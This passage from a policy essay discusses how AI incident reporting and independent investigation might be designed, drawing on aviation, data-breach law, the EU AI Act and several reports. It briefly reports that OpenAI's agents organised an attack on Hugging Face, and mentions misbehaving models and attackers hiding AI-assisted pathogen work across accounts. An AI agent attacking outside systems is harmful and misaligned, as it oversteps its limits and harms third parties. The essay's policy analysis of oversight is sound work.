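Better information about small incidents would help legislators write laws for more than the latest one. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They break the design of a system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
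- who sends the reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or punishing it

The first choice affects most of the others. People report their own mistakes less readily to an agency that can fine them, which is why few systems manage both learning and accountability. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement.

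The railways copied this system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect AI would have similar trouble. AI companies compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

Mandatory reporting has sometimes worked. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used this loophole to avoid reporting thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

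By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that recent laws tend to use narrow categories based on harm, while public databases often include near misses. Under the European law, for example, an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, only the last category could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in.

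A rule like that would miss most of the useful evidence if AI resembles medicine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A sensible design would probably combine compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator with a separate system for confidential reports of near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. The confidential system would resemble the laboratory reporting system that Congress failed to create in 2009. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also recommends that compulsory reports go to an independent outside body.

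Cost is a weak objection to incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company has reporting costs only when something goes wrong, and that the government can ask for less paperwork after minor incidents.

### Who investigates

Even with incident reporting, the company itself still explains what happened. Wei and Heim model an outside investigator on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate anyone. The board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and access to the findings gives them a reason to cooperate.

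Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn from failures as aviation does. After a crash, engineers can trace the fault to a particular part. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. This is a limit, but investigators can answer many useful questions without understanding the model's inner workings. OpenAI's investigators read transcripts and learned a good deal about how the company's agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face.

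Records are the more immediate problem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists reasons a company's logs might not show that AI had helped someone make a pathogen. The company may have deleted the conversations or may prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use a downloaded model, which leaves no central record. A rule on how long companies must keep logs, and an investigator with a legal right to see them, could deal with deletion and concealment but not with multiple accounts or downloaded models.

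Such an investigator would be most valuable after a large harm with a disputed cause. WHO's advisers could not assess the possibility of a laboratory accident in Wuhan because China withheld the records they asked for. Congress could pass a law to prevent an American AI company from withholding such records, but it would have to do so before the disaster.
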